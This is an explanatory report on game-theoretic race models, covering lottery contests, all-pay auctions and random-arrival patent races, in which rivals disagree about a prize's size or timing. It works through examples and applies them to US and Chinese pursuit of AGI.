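# Race models in which rivals disagree about the size and timing of the prize

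## What a race model contains and what disagreement adds

A race model is a game-theoretic description of rivals who spend effort to reach a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first. Economists use such models to study firms competing for a patent, and the same mathematics applies to arms races and to contests between laboratories or governments to develop a new technology. Most of these models assume that the players, even if they know different things, would agree on the size of the prize and the odds of reaching it if they had the same facts. Without that assumption, one side can race hard for a prize that the other thinks is small, distant or imaginary, and each has to decide how to respond to a rival it considers mistaken. The American and Chinese pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be a race of this kind.

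### The parts of the model

A simple race model has two players, which may be firms, laboratories or governments. Each chooses how much effort to make, where effort means money, staff, computing power or anything else that brings the goal closer. Effort uses up resources that the loser does not get back. The prize is the payoff from finishing first. A rule turns the two efforts into each player's chance of winning. Under the simplest rule, the lottery contest, a player's chance equals its share of total effort, so a side that does 60 per cent of the work wins 60 per cent of the time. Under more decisive rules, a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning by more, and at the extreme any lead makes winning certain.

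A race model can be static or dynamic. In a static model, the players choose once and a single random draw decides the outcome. In a dynamic model, they spend month after month, and the modeller needs a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a breakthrough, given that none has happened yet. In both, a prize that is years away is worth less than the same prize today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a prize of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth about 39 now.

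Suppose both players value the prize at 100 and compete in a lottery contest. A player that spends x against a rival that spends y expects a payoff of 100·x/(x + y) − x. Its best reply is the x that maximizes this payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x + y)² = 100y, or x = 10√y − y.

| Rival's effort | 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 9 | 16 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

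When the rival's effort is below 25, the player responds to an increase by working harder too, which makes their efforts strategic complements. Above 25 the efforts become strategic substitutes, so the player cuts back as the rival works harder, and it drops out when the rival's effort reaches 100. A rival's enthusiasm can therefore lead the player to work harder or to give up in the same contest, depending on how much effort the rival is already making.

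A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other. Here, each player spends 25 in equilibrium. Each wins half the time, so it collects 50 on average and keeps 25 after subtracting what it spent. Together they spend half the prize competing for it. If each spent only 1, the odds would be the same and each would keep 49 on average. But the best reply to 1 is 9, so an agreement to spend 1 would not hold without some means of enforcing it.

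### What a rival can doubt, and why rivals act differently

Here, the believer is the side that thinks the prize is larger, nearer or more likely, and the sceptic is its opponent. If the believer values the prize at 100, the sceptic might value it at 25 for any of three reasons. It might think the technology will earn only that much. It might agree that the prize is worth 100 but expect the winner to wait fourteen and a half years for it, which makes it worth about 25 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Or it might expect the full 100 soon if the technology can be built, but think there is a one-in-four chance that it can be.

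A rival may be sceptical because it doubts that the technology is possible, thinks it is distant, or expects a small prize. In a static contest, these sceptics spend the same amount if their expected present values are the same. Over time they behave differently, which a model can't capture if it records only that each sceptic "values the prize less". A rival that doubts the technology is possible treats every year without success as a further reason to give up. One that merely thinks it is distant expected the early years to bring no success, so they don't discourage it. Rivals learn little about the size of the prize until somebody wins it.

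With values of 100 and 25, the equilibrium efforts are 16 and 4, and the believer wins four times in five. The table gives 16 as the believer's best reply to 4, and the sceptic's best reply, 5√y − y, is 4 when y is 16. But the same pair of numbers can come from quite different situations.

Rivals who agree about everything may still value the prize differently if one owns a factory that could use the patent immediately and the other does not. Both are right about what the prize is worth to them, and learning more about the technology need not make their valuations converge.

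The rivals may have private information, which means they started from the same prior (the probability a player assigns before the game brings any evidence) but have since seen different things. Each rival's effort is then a clue to what it has seen. If a laboratory with a secret test result hires two hundred engineers, its competitor should wonder what it knows and may raise its own estimate. The equilibrium will also usually differ from 16 and 4, because each side has to guess what the other has seen.

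Or the rivals may be in open disagreement: they hold different priors, know that they do, and do not treat each other's views as evidence. The sceptic then learns nothing new from the hiring spree, because it already knew the believer's view. In a one-shot contest, open disagreement and different stakes produce identical spending, so an observer cannot distinguish them from budgets alone. The distinction still matters for anyone who wants to slow the race. Sharing test results can resolve a disagreement that comes from private information. Strong enough public evidence may narrow an open disagreement, but it does not change a difference in stakes.

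### Why economists usually rule out open disagreement

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, observed that the "vast majority" of economic work on differing information relies on a common prior, openly or tacitly. He asked why economists had accepted that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. The usual defence goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. On this view, any difference in their probabilities must come from a difference in their information.

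Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different information. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the narrowest event that is common knowledge between the two people and divides it into the different pieces of information that the first person might have. On every piece, that person must give the same probability, q₁, or else q₁ would not be common knowledge. Averaging over the pieces shows that the probability of the event in question, given what is common knowledge, is q₁. The same steps for the second person give q₂. If the two people share a prior, these are the same conditional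 probability, so q₁ = q₂, but if their priors differ, q₁ and q₂ need not be equal.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same uniform prior and each sees one toss, heads for one and tails for the other. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Competitors have reasons to conceal and mislead, so their private information can stay private, but if they share a prior, a sincere difference in their probabilities cannot last once both acknowledge it.

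Aumann was unsure what to conclude. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi's view, but added that each may suspect the other of systematic errors of reasoning. Morris, quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), pressed the point harder, arguing that common priors would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Lederman answers that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior. For instance, it must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update on it by the standard rule. He constructs six examples in which a weaker assumption of this sort lets people with a common prior disagree openly. Public disagreement about a technology is therefore only weak evidence that the priors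 differ.

### The case for allowing it

Novelty gives better grounds for disagreement. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris (1995) imagined two traders estimating how often an asset with no history will pay a dividend. One starts from a uniform prior and, after s payments in t periods, puts the chance of a payment in the next period at (s + 1)/(t + 2). The other uses a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for cases of ignorance and arrives at (s + ½)/(t + 1). Both begin at one half. After nine periods without a payment, the uniform prior gives about 9 per cent and the Jeffreys prior 5 per cent, although the traders have seen the same record and neither has made a mistake. Morris calculated that, with an interest rate of 5 per cent and no short selling, a small difference of this kind can raise the opening price 8 per cent above what either trader thinks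 the asset is worth to hold, because each hopes to resell it to the other.

He was writing about newly listed companies, and concluded that differing priors are reasonable when a case involves something "genuinely new". An unprecedented technology fits that description at least as well as a share offering.

Seeing the same evidence may not bring rivals to agree, although economists often argue that it will. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied two people who have different priors, watch the same endless series of public signals, and are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth. However small that uncertainty is, it can take a form that leaves them far apart for good. Whether it does depends on how much weight they give to remote possibilities. If their uncertainty follows a normal distribution, for example,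 they still end up agreeing. Readers of AI test scores are in a similar position. One takes a high score as a step towards general intelligence and another takes it as skill at tests, and more scores of the same sort may not settle the disagreement.

Models with different priors face serious objections. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, complain that such models impose "virtually no discipline" on how one person's beliefs relate to another's, so a modeller can choose the beliefs that deliver the desired result. Morris answered that economists allow themselves the same freedom with tastes. That is fair, but the modeller must then show which conclusions hold for a wide range of priors. Hanson (2006) argued that rational people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. A believer who concedes that another upbringing would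 have made it a sceptic, and that upbringing has no bearing on whether the technology works, has little ground for preferring its own view. Each side in an open disagreement must therefore think that its prior has the better origin. If it thinks so because it has seen the systems at closer range, the disagreement comes from private information rather than different priors.

### What each side knows of the other's belief

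In a Nash equilibrium, each player's effort is a best response to the other's actual effort, so each has to predict what the other will do. With a common prior and no private information, a player can do this by working out what it would do in the rival's position. When the players openly disagree, a player can't infer the rival's beliefs from its own, so the modeller has to assume something about what each player knows of the other's beliefs. The usual assumption is that each knows the other's prior and thinks it is wrong. The efforts of 16 and 4 above depend on this assumption.

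Suppose instead that each side wrongly assumes the other shares its opinion of the prize. The believer expects an even contest for 100 and spends 25, while the sceptic expects an even contest for 25 and spends 6.25. Total effort rises from 20 to 31.25, though neither side's opinion of the prize has changed. Neither choice is a best reply to the other, because a sceptic that foresaw an effort of 25 would have stayed out, and a believer that foresaw 6.25 would have spent 18.75.

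Bonomi (2025), in *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion*, found a similar dependence among colleagues, who unlike rivals gain from each other's work. In his model, colleagues work over two periods with a technology whose returns may be high or low. An optimist works harder in the first period when the others are pessimistic, because a visible success would persuade them and make them work harder in the second. The extra output disappears if everyone wrongly assumes that the others already agree with them.

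### AGI and the two countries

Throughout this report, AGI means AI systems that can achieve human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. The definition comes from *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It sets no date or test for AGI, and *Superpowers and AGI* allows that AGI might emerge without any distinct or observable moment of arrival. If so, a race model with a finishing line simplifies what happens. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but that phrase covers AI in general, not AGI specifically. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*,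 so some apparent disagreement about the prize may come from rivals talking about different things.

People in the United States and China appear to see different prizes in the same technology. American stakeholders expect transformative gains to be imminent and invest accordingly, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. CNAS judges that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Both are American readings, and views vary within each country, so "believer" and "sceptic" are at best rough labels. Differences in behaviour also don't prove that beliefs differ. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, suggested to Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced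 chips and too little capital for an all-out bet on AGI to make sense. That would be true even if they valued the prize as highly as their American rivals do.

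## A contest in which each side puts its own value on the prize

The efforts of 16 and 4 in the earlier example come from a general formula. Suppose one side values the prize at V₁ and spends x₁, while its rival values it at V₂ and spends x₂. They compete in a lottery contest, each knows the other's valuation, and neither valuation changes. Setting the derivative of each side's expected payoff to zero, as before, gives the best-reply conditions V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 for the first side and V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 for the rival.

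Both left-hand sides equal 1, so V₁x₂ = V₂x₁, and the efforts are in the same ratio as the values. Putting x₂ = x₁V₂/V₁ into the first condition gives

x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

and the same formula with the numbers swapped gives x₂. The first side wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂) and expects to keep V₁³/(V₁ + V₂)² after paying for its effort, as Wärneryd showed in *Informational Aspects of Conflict* (2010). Together the two sides spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂).

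In Wärneryd's model, the prize is actually worth different amounts to the two rivals. Treating V₁ and V₂ as two opinions about the value of a single prize extends his model but doesn't change the algebra, because each side acts on its own value and needs only to predict the other's effort. The payoffs then become what each side expects to gain, and when the opinions differ, at least one of those expectations is wrong.

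### Escalation and retreat

The derivative of x₁ with respect to V₂ is V₁²(V₁ − V₂)/(V₁ + V₂)³, which has the same sign as V₁ − V₂. So when the rival comes to value the prize more, the first side increases its effort if it still values the prize more than the rival does, and reduces its effort if it already values the prize less. The table is for a side that values the prize at 20.

| Rival's value | 5 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
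|---|---|---|---|---|
| This side's effort | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Rival's effort | 0.8 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 16.5 |
| This side's chance of winning | 80% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| This side's expected payoff | 12.8 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The sceptic spends less in the last column because its last unit of effort would otherwise cost more than it was worth. If the sceptic kept spending 2.8 after the believer had gone from 13.9 to 16.5, that unit would add only 4.4 percentage points to its chance of winning. The sceptic values the prize at 20, so the gain is worth 0.89, less than the unit's cost of 1.

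Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, called the player more likely to win the favourite and the other the underdog. In this contest the believer is the favourite. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, allowed the returns to effort to vary and found the same pattern. Raising the underdog's value makes both sides work harder, while raising the favourite's makes the favourite work harder and the underdog less hard. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, extended the rule beyond the lottery formula, proving it for a large family of contests in which luck affects performance, provided it affects both sides in the same way. If the two sides use different kinds of technology, such as one with steady results and one with erratic results, the favourite may no longer work harder when the underdog does.

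Total spending depends mostly on the sceptic's value. If the believer values the prize at 100 and the sceptic values it at 20, they spend 16.7 in total. Lowering the believer's value by 10 reduces the total by 0.3, while lowering the sceptic's by 10 reduces it by 7.6. The believer never spends more than the sceptic thinks the prize is worth, because that much effort is enough to drive the sceptic out. Persuading the believer to lower its value therefore reduces the total only slightly until that value is close to the sceptic's. Persuading the sceptic that the prize is worth 100 triples the total to 50.

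Disagreement can also lower spending by itself. Two sides that both value the prize at 60 spend 30 in total. If they value it at 100 and 20, the average is the same, but they spend little more than half as much. Wärneryd showed that in the lottery contest, total spending always falls as the values move apart around a fixed average. Kirkegaard found that in a wider family of contests, total effort can rise or fall as values become less equal, so the finding that disagreement lowers spending is much less secure than the rule about escalation and retreat.

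Evidence from real contests supports only part of the theory. A related model, in which one player is more able than the other, predicts that both will make less effort as the gap in ability grows, the stronger player because it expects the weaker one to ease off. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) studied darts players and found that the stronger ones departed from this prediction. It suggests that they may not foresee their opponents' drop in effort. A believer that makes the same mistake will keep racing against a sceptic that has already slowed down.

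### When the sceptic leaves

The sceptic in the table reduces effort but never drops out. According to the general solution in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), at least two contestants always stay active in a lottery contest with no costs other than effort. If one of two rivals spent nothing, the other could win with very little effort, and the first would then gain by competing again.

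A fixed cost can make the sceptic quit. Suppose each side must pay 0.3 to stay in the contest, perhaps to keep a laboratory open, and both announce whether they are staying before they choose their efforts. Against a rival that values the prize at 100, the sceptic expects to gain 0.56 before the fixed cost and 0.26 after it, so it stays. Against a rival that values the prize at 200, it expects to gain 0.17 before the fixed cost, which is less than the cost, so it quits. The sceptic switches from staying to quitting when the rival's value reaches about 143.

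Once the sceptic has left for good, the believer needs only a token effort to win, and total spending collapses. Greater enthusiasm on one side can therefore end a race. But if the sceptic can reopen its laboratory at any time, the believer has to spend enough to keep it out. A side with value V can earn at most (√V − √y)² against a known effort y. If the sceptic's V is 20, the believer must spend at least 15.4 to hold that maximum below 0.3. The believer would have spent 16.5 with the sceptic still competing, so it saves very little when the sceptic can easily return.

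A second believer can keep the sceptic out of the contest even if there is no fixed cost of entering. Two rivals that each value the prize at 100 spend 50 in total, and a third contestant joins only if it values the prize at more than 50.

The sceptic may also leave because the believer commits first. Dixit found that a favourite able to commit will choose more effort than it would if both sides chose at once, and that an underdog will choose less. With values of 100 and 20, a believer that moves first spends 20, the sceptic spends nothing, and the believer keeps 80 instead of the 69.4 it expects when they choose together. If the sceptic moves first, it spends only 1, and the believer's best reply is 9. Compared with choosing together, the sceptic's expected payoff rises from 0.56 to 1 and the believer's from 69.4 to 81, so both sides prefer this order to either alternative. Wärneryd reports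 that Kyung Hwan Baik and Jason Shogren proved a general result: when rivals can choose their timing, the underdog commits first, the favourite second, and total effort is lower than if they had moved together.

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested the contest in a laboratory and found that favourites who moved first did overcommit and that underdogs often gave the best reply. Outside the laboratory, commitment requires that the first mover cannot take its effort back and that its rival sees it. For example, a government that announces a large research budget has not committed much if a later government can cancel it. Wärneryd recounts the economist Kyle Bagwell's argument that even slight doubt about whether the rival has seen the commitment correctly can undo its effect, although other theorists dispute this.

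### Turning an arrival date into a value

Rivals often disagree about when a prize will arrive, not about how large it will be. The simplest way to fit this into the contest is to convert each side's expected date into a present value,

V = B·exp(−rT)

where B is the undiscounted prize, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years until the winner collects. (This formula discounts continuously, so its values come out slightly lower than those from yearly discounting.)

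If a believer expects the prize in 3 years and a sceptic expects it in 15, then at a discount rate of 10 per cent the believer values it at 0.74 of B and the sceptic at 0.22. If B is 100, they spend 13.2 and 4.0, and the believer wins 77 per cent of the time. The ratio of the two values is exp(r(T₂ − T₁)), so the odds depend only on the discount rate and the gap between the dates. The same twelve-year gap affects the odds much less when the rivals are more patient. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the values are 91 and 64, the believer wins 59 per cent of the time, and total spending rises from 17 to 38.

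This conversion works only when both sides spend now, the date does not depend on how much they spend, and each is sure of its date. If effort brings the breakthrough nearer, T depends on x₁ and x₂, and the modeller needs a race with random arrival instead. If the sides can spread their spending over time, a sceptic can wait. Twelve years from now it will be 3 years from its expected date and will value the prize at 0.74 of B, just as the believer does today, so it may be spending little now because it plans to spend later. Waiting makes sense only if a late starter can still catch up.

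A side that is unsure of the date should value the prize more than if it were certain of the average date. If it thinks 3 years and 27 years equally likely, the average is 15 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, it should value the prize at 0.40 of B, almost all of which comes from the early date. The formula gives only 0.22 for 15 years. Someone who asks a government for its best guess of the date and then applies the formula can therefore mistake a rival that is unsure of the date for one that is sceptical.

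The formula also leaves out what the rivals learn as the years pass, because it describes a contest that takes place only once. If the fourth year arrives without a breakthrough, the believer knows it was wrong and has to choose a new T.

### When the highest effort always wins

The all-pay auction is the most decisive contest, because the side that makes the greater effort is certain to win. Neither side recovers what it spent. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, describe it as the limit of increasingly decisive Tullock contests.

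When the believer values the prize at 100 and the sceptic values it at 20, no pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. If the believer were known to spend 10, the sceptic would spend slightly more, the believer would top that, and so on up to 20, where the sceptic would give up. The believer could then win with almost nothing, so the sceptic would return. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose their efforts at random. The believer picks an effort between 0 and 20, with every amount equally likely. The sceptic spends nothing with probability (100 − 20)/100, or 80 per cent, and otherwise picks in the same way as the believer.

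Neither side can improve on this. A sceptic that spends x wins with probability x/20, so it expects 20·x/20 − x, which is zero whatever x is. A believer that spends x wins with probability (80 + x)/100, so it expects 80 + x − x, which is always 80. The believer spends 10 on average and the sceptic spends 2.

Baye and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work, including Hillman and Riley's *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989). Hillman and Riley wanted to explain why so few groups lobby for political favours and why those groups spend so little compared with what the favours are worth. They argued that unequal values keep low-value contenders from taking part.

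| | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, values 60 and 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Total spending, values 100 and 20 | 16.7 | 12 |
| Total spending, values 200 and 20 | 18.2 | 11 |
| Sceptic's chance of winning, values 100 and 20 | 17% | 10% |

In the all-pay auction, rivals who agree on the prize's value together spend all of it, twice as much as in the lottery contest. Disagreement cuts that total by four fifths. Raising the believer's value from 100 to 200 doesn't change the believer's spending, which never needs to exceed 20, but it makes the sceptic stay out 90 per cent of the time. Total spending therefore falls, whereas in the lottery contest it rises. Predicting whether one side's growing conviction will increase total spending requires knowing how decisive the race is, which can only be guessed for a technology that nobody has built yet.

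### What a mistaken belief costs

Suppose the prize in the lottery contest turns out to be worth 20, as the sceptic thought. The believer, which valued it at 100, has spent 13.9 for a five-in-six chance of winning, so it gains 2.8 on average, while the sceptic gains 0.56. The believer does better despite being wrong because its overspending led the sceptic to spend less. If both had valued the prize at 20, each would have gained 5 on average.

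Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, found that moderate overconfidence can improve a contestant's results relative to an unbiased rival's and can even make the contestant better off in absolute terms. Their overconfident contestant underrates the cost of its own effort, which affects its choices in the same way as overrating the prize. For example, suppose the prize is really worth 30 to one side and 20 to the other. If the stronger side believes it is worth 60, its true expected payoff rises from 10.8 to 11.25. The error has the same effect as Dixit's commitment, but only if the rival knows about the error and adjusts to it.

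A side that overrates its own skill can behave quite differently. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies contestants who know the prize and the costs but think their effort counts for more than it does. Each knows that its rivals think the same of themselves and believes they are mistaken, so they disagree openly. If two rivals value the prize at 100 and each thinks its effort counts double, each spends 22.2 instead of the 25 it would spend if it judged its effort correctly, because each is confident of winning and sees less need for effort. With more contestants the effect can reverse. Five such rivals each spend 22.2 instead of 16, for a total of 111 on a prize worth 100.

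Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that overconfident people seldom overrate the reward, since political leaders and managers usually understand the stakes and misjudge only their chances. That seems right for an election or a job with a known salary, but less convincing for a prize that nobody has won before. A laboratory that says it is "confident about AGI" might mean that the technology will be enormously valuable or that its own researchers are the best. In a two-player contest, the first belief raises the laboratory's spending and the second lowers it.

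### When one side knows more about the prize

In all these examples, each side knows the other's opinion and learns nothing from it. The contest is different when one side has private information. Suppose the prize is worth the same to both sides, either 100 or 20 with equal probability, and one side knows which while the other knows only the odds. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) showed that in a lottery contest of this kind, the two sides spend less than they would if both knew the value or if neither did. The uninformed side is also more likely to win.

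The uninformed side must choose one effort, y, for both cases. The informed side has seen the value, so its best reply is √(100y) − y when the value is 100 and √(20y) − y when it is 20. Substituting these replies into the uninformed side's best-reply condition gives ½√(100/y) + ½√(20/y) = 2, so y is 13.1.

| | Prize worth 100 | Prize worth 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed side's effort | 23.1 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
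| Uninformed side's effort | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Uninformed side's chance of winning | 36% | 81% | 59% |

The uninformed side wins more often, but mainly when the prize is small. Winning therefore suggests that the prize was the small one, a form of what auction theorists call the winner's curse. The uninformed side allows for this by behaving as if the prize were worth 52 rather than its average of 60. It expects to keep 13.1, compared with 20.7 for its rival. Total spending averages 26.2, compared with 30 if both sides were informed or both uninformed.

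Each side therefore has a reason to investigate. If neither knows the value, each expects a payoff of 15. If only one side learns it, that side's payoff rises to 20.7 and its rival's falls to 13.1. The rival can get back to 15 by learning the value too. When investigating costs less than 1.9, both sides investigate and end up worse off than if neither had.

Which side wins more often depends on the type of contest. Wärneryd (2013) proved in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* that the informed and uninformed sides win equally often in the all-pay auction. Average efforts, which are equal in the table, can also differ between the sides. Aiche, Einy and colleagues (2017) found in *Information in Tullock Contests* that the better-informed side spends less than its rival on average if the cost of extra effort rises steeply enough, and more if it rises slowly.

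Unlike this uninformed side, a sceptic in open disagreement has a firm view of the prize and does not think that winning would be bad news or that the believer's spending reveals anything. With values of 100 and 20, it wins 17 per cent of the time rather than 59. Wärneryd's 2010 survey describes a similar contrast in the study of war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that two states that meet on a battlefield should each suspect a mistake, because correct estimates of their chances would have left at least one of them unwilling to fight. That reasoning works if each state thinks the other may have seen something it has not, but a state that considers its enemy deluded has no reason to reconsider.

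Disclosure also has different effects. When the informed side in the example reveals what it knows, average spending rises from 26.2 to 30. In an open disagreement, revealing an opinion that the rival already knew changes nothing, but evidence strong enough to change minds can raise or lower spending. With starting values of 100 and 20, total spending goes from 16.7 to 50 if the sceptic adopts the believer's value, and to 10 if the believer adopts the sceptic's.

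Rivals may also keep their opinions of the prize secret. A side that has made up its mind would not change its own valuation if it learned a rival's, so another of Wärneryd's models fits this case, although he wrote it for rivals whose stakes differ. Each side values the prize at 100 or 20 with equal probability, independently of the other, and knows only its own value. A side with the high value spends 19.4 and a side with the low value spends 3.9. Average total spending is 23.3, the same as if both values were public, whereas hiding evidence about the prize lowered average spending in the earlier example. Wärneryd cautions that economists can solve few such cases and know little about lottery contests in which one side is more likely than the other to hold the high value.

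## A race with random arrival when rivals disagree on how near the breakthrough is

In the classic models of a patent race, effort improves a side's odds of winning and also makes the breakthrough come sooner, whereas in the lottery contest it only improves the odds. A side that makes effort x has a hazard rate of a·x, where a measures how productive effort is, and the first breakthrough by either side ends the race. If a is 0.1 a year and only one side is racing, with an effort of 1, a breakthrough takes ten years on average. If a second side makes the same effort, the hazard rates add up to 0.2 a year and the average wait falls to five years. Each side's chance of finishing first is its share of the total hazard rate.

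In a race with a constant hazard rate, a laboratory that has worked for eight years is no closer to success than one that started this morning with the same staff. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can pull ahead. The model is still the simplest setting in which rivals can disagree about how near the breakthrough is, because the believer only has to assign a higher hazard rate to the same effort than the sceptic does.

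### Paying once or paying until someone succeeds

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm buys its hazard rate with one payment at the start. He found that when more firms compete, each spends less, but the first breakthrough comes sooner on average. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, replaced most of the initial payment with a running cost that stops as soon as any firm succeeds. They found, contrary to Loury, that firms each spend at a higher rate when they have more competitors.

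Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explained why the effect of a new competitor depends on how firms pay for research. In Loury's model, a new competitor lowers a firm's chance of winning but doesn't change what the firm spends. When firms pay as they go, a new competitor also makes the race likely to end sooner, so each firm expects to pay for fewer years. Reinganum thought paying as they go was more realistic, since a firm can stop work once a rival holds the patent.

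An example with a prize of 10, a discount rate of 5 per cent and a = 0.1 shows the size of the reversal. If firms pay x up front, adding a third firm to a two-firm race cuts each firm's effort from 2.48 to 2.14. If they instead pay x²/2 a year until someone succeeds, adding the third firm raises each firm's effort from 0.77 to 0.84.

Reinganum's own model lets firms vary their effort over time. They work harder as they approach a final date, after which they abandon the project as infeasible. Doraszelski (2008) showed in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* that effort stays constant if the final date is removed and the prize is discounted in the same way as the costs. Disagreement is easiest to introduce in this constant-effort version.

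### Two opinions of how productive effort is

The rivals in all these models share one value of a. Reinganum allowed the odds of success to be subjective, but only if they form a distribution "upon which all players agree". The results below for a sceptic facing a believer drop that condition, so they are an extension of the published models and not findings from the literature.

Suppose each side thinks that effort is equally productive whoever makes it, but the believer's a is higher than the sceptic's. Each knows the other's a and considers it wrong. While the race lasts, a side that makes effort x pays x²/2 a year, and its rival makes effort y. The side's expected payoff, calculated with its own a, is

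W = (aVx − x²/2)/(r + ax + ay)

where V is the prize and r is the discount rate. The top line is what the side expects to gain from a year of racing, less the year's cost. Dividing by r + ax + ay turns this into a present value, because discounting and the chance that somebody finishes both reduce what later years are worth. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

(a/2)x² + (r + ay)x − aV(r + ay) = 0

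and the best reply is the positive solution. The yearly cost has to rise faster than effort for this to work. If every unit of effort cost 1 a year, a side with aV above 1 would want to make unlimited effort.

Rearranging the same condition gives x = a(V − W). The left side is the yearly cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the resulting increase in hazard multiplied by the gain from winning. That gain is V − W rather than V because winning ends a race that was already worth W to the side. When the rival works harder, W falls, so the gain from winning rises and so does the best reply. The slope of the best reply is a(aV − x)/(r + ax + ay), which is always positive because W is positive and x therefore stays below aV.

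Efforts are therefore strategic complements at every level, so more effort by one side never makes the other cut back, though the response flattens out. With V at 10, r at 0.05 and a at 0.1, the sceptic's best reply is 0.62 if the rival makes no effort, 0.79 if the rival's effort is 1, 0.92 if it is 5 and 0.99 if it is 50, and it never reaches 1.

In the table, the sceptic's a is 0.1 and the believer's is 0.3.

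| | Two sceptics | Sceptic and believer | Two believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sceptic's effort | 0.77 | 0.84 | – |
| Each believer's effort | – | 1.65 | 2.05 |
| Total effort | 1.54 | 2.48 | 4.10 |
| Average wait if a is 0.1 | 6.5 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Average wait if a is 0.3 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |

The sceptic's effort rises by only 9 per cent, from 0.77 to 0.84, when its rival turns from sceptic to believer. In the lottery contest, by contrast, a sceptic facing a keener rival spends less. Here it works harder even though it still thinks the prize is just as distant and the race is now worth less to it (1.63 instead of 2.32). It reacts to the rival's effort, whatever the reason for that effort, so a rival that agreed about a but valued the prize at 30 would also raise the sceptic's effort to 0.84.

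The two sides agree that the sceptic has a 34 per cent chance of winning. On the sceptic's view, this is 0.1 × 0.84 divided by the total hazard. On the believer's view, it is 0.3 × 0.84 divided by a total three times as large, which gives the same result. They disagree only about the wait, which the believer expects to average 1.3 years and the sceptic 4.0.

Convincing the sceptic changes total effort much more than convincing the believer does. If the sceptic adopts the believer's a, its own effort rises from 0.84 to 2.05 and the believer's rises in response from 1.65 to 2.05, which takes total effort from 2.48 to about 4.10. If the believer instead adopts the sceptic's a, total effort falls to 1.54.

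An entry fee can make a sceptic stay out of a race in which it would otherwise have raised its effort against a believer. Lee and Wilde included such a fee in their model, on top of the running cost. Suppose the fee is 2, and both sides announce whether they will enter before choosing their efforts. A sceptic facing another sceptic expects 2.32 from the race before the fee, so it enters. Facing a believer, it expects 1.63, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. With no rival, the believer makes an effort of 0.85 instead of 1.65. If the sceptic was right about a, the average wait rises from 4.0 years to nearly 12. A rival's change from sceptic to believer can therefore speed up the breakthrough or delay it, depending on whether the other side still enters.

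Neither side revises its beliefs during this race. Before it starts, the believer puts the chance of five years without a breakthrough at about 2 per cent, and the sceptic puts it at 29 per cent. If those five years do pass without one, the believer still expects success in another 1.3 years on average. Real rivals would start to revise their beliefs well before then, and representing that requires a different kind of model.

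### When the bill comes first

Now suppose each side pays x once, at the start, as in Loury's model. Its expected payoff becomes

aVx/(r + ax + ay) − x

Without discounting, r is zero and a cancels, leaving Vx/(x + y) − x, the payoff in a lottery contest. Two rivals who value the prize at 10 spend 2.5 each, even if one expects a breakthrough next year and the other in fifty years. The sceptic spends its money up front, and a late prize is worth as much to it as an early one. Disagreement about timing alone therefore has no effect, but disagreement about the size of the prize still matters as much as before.

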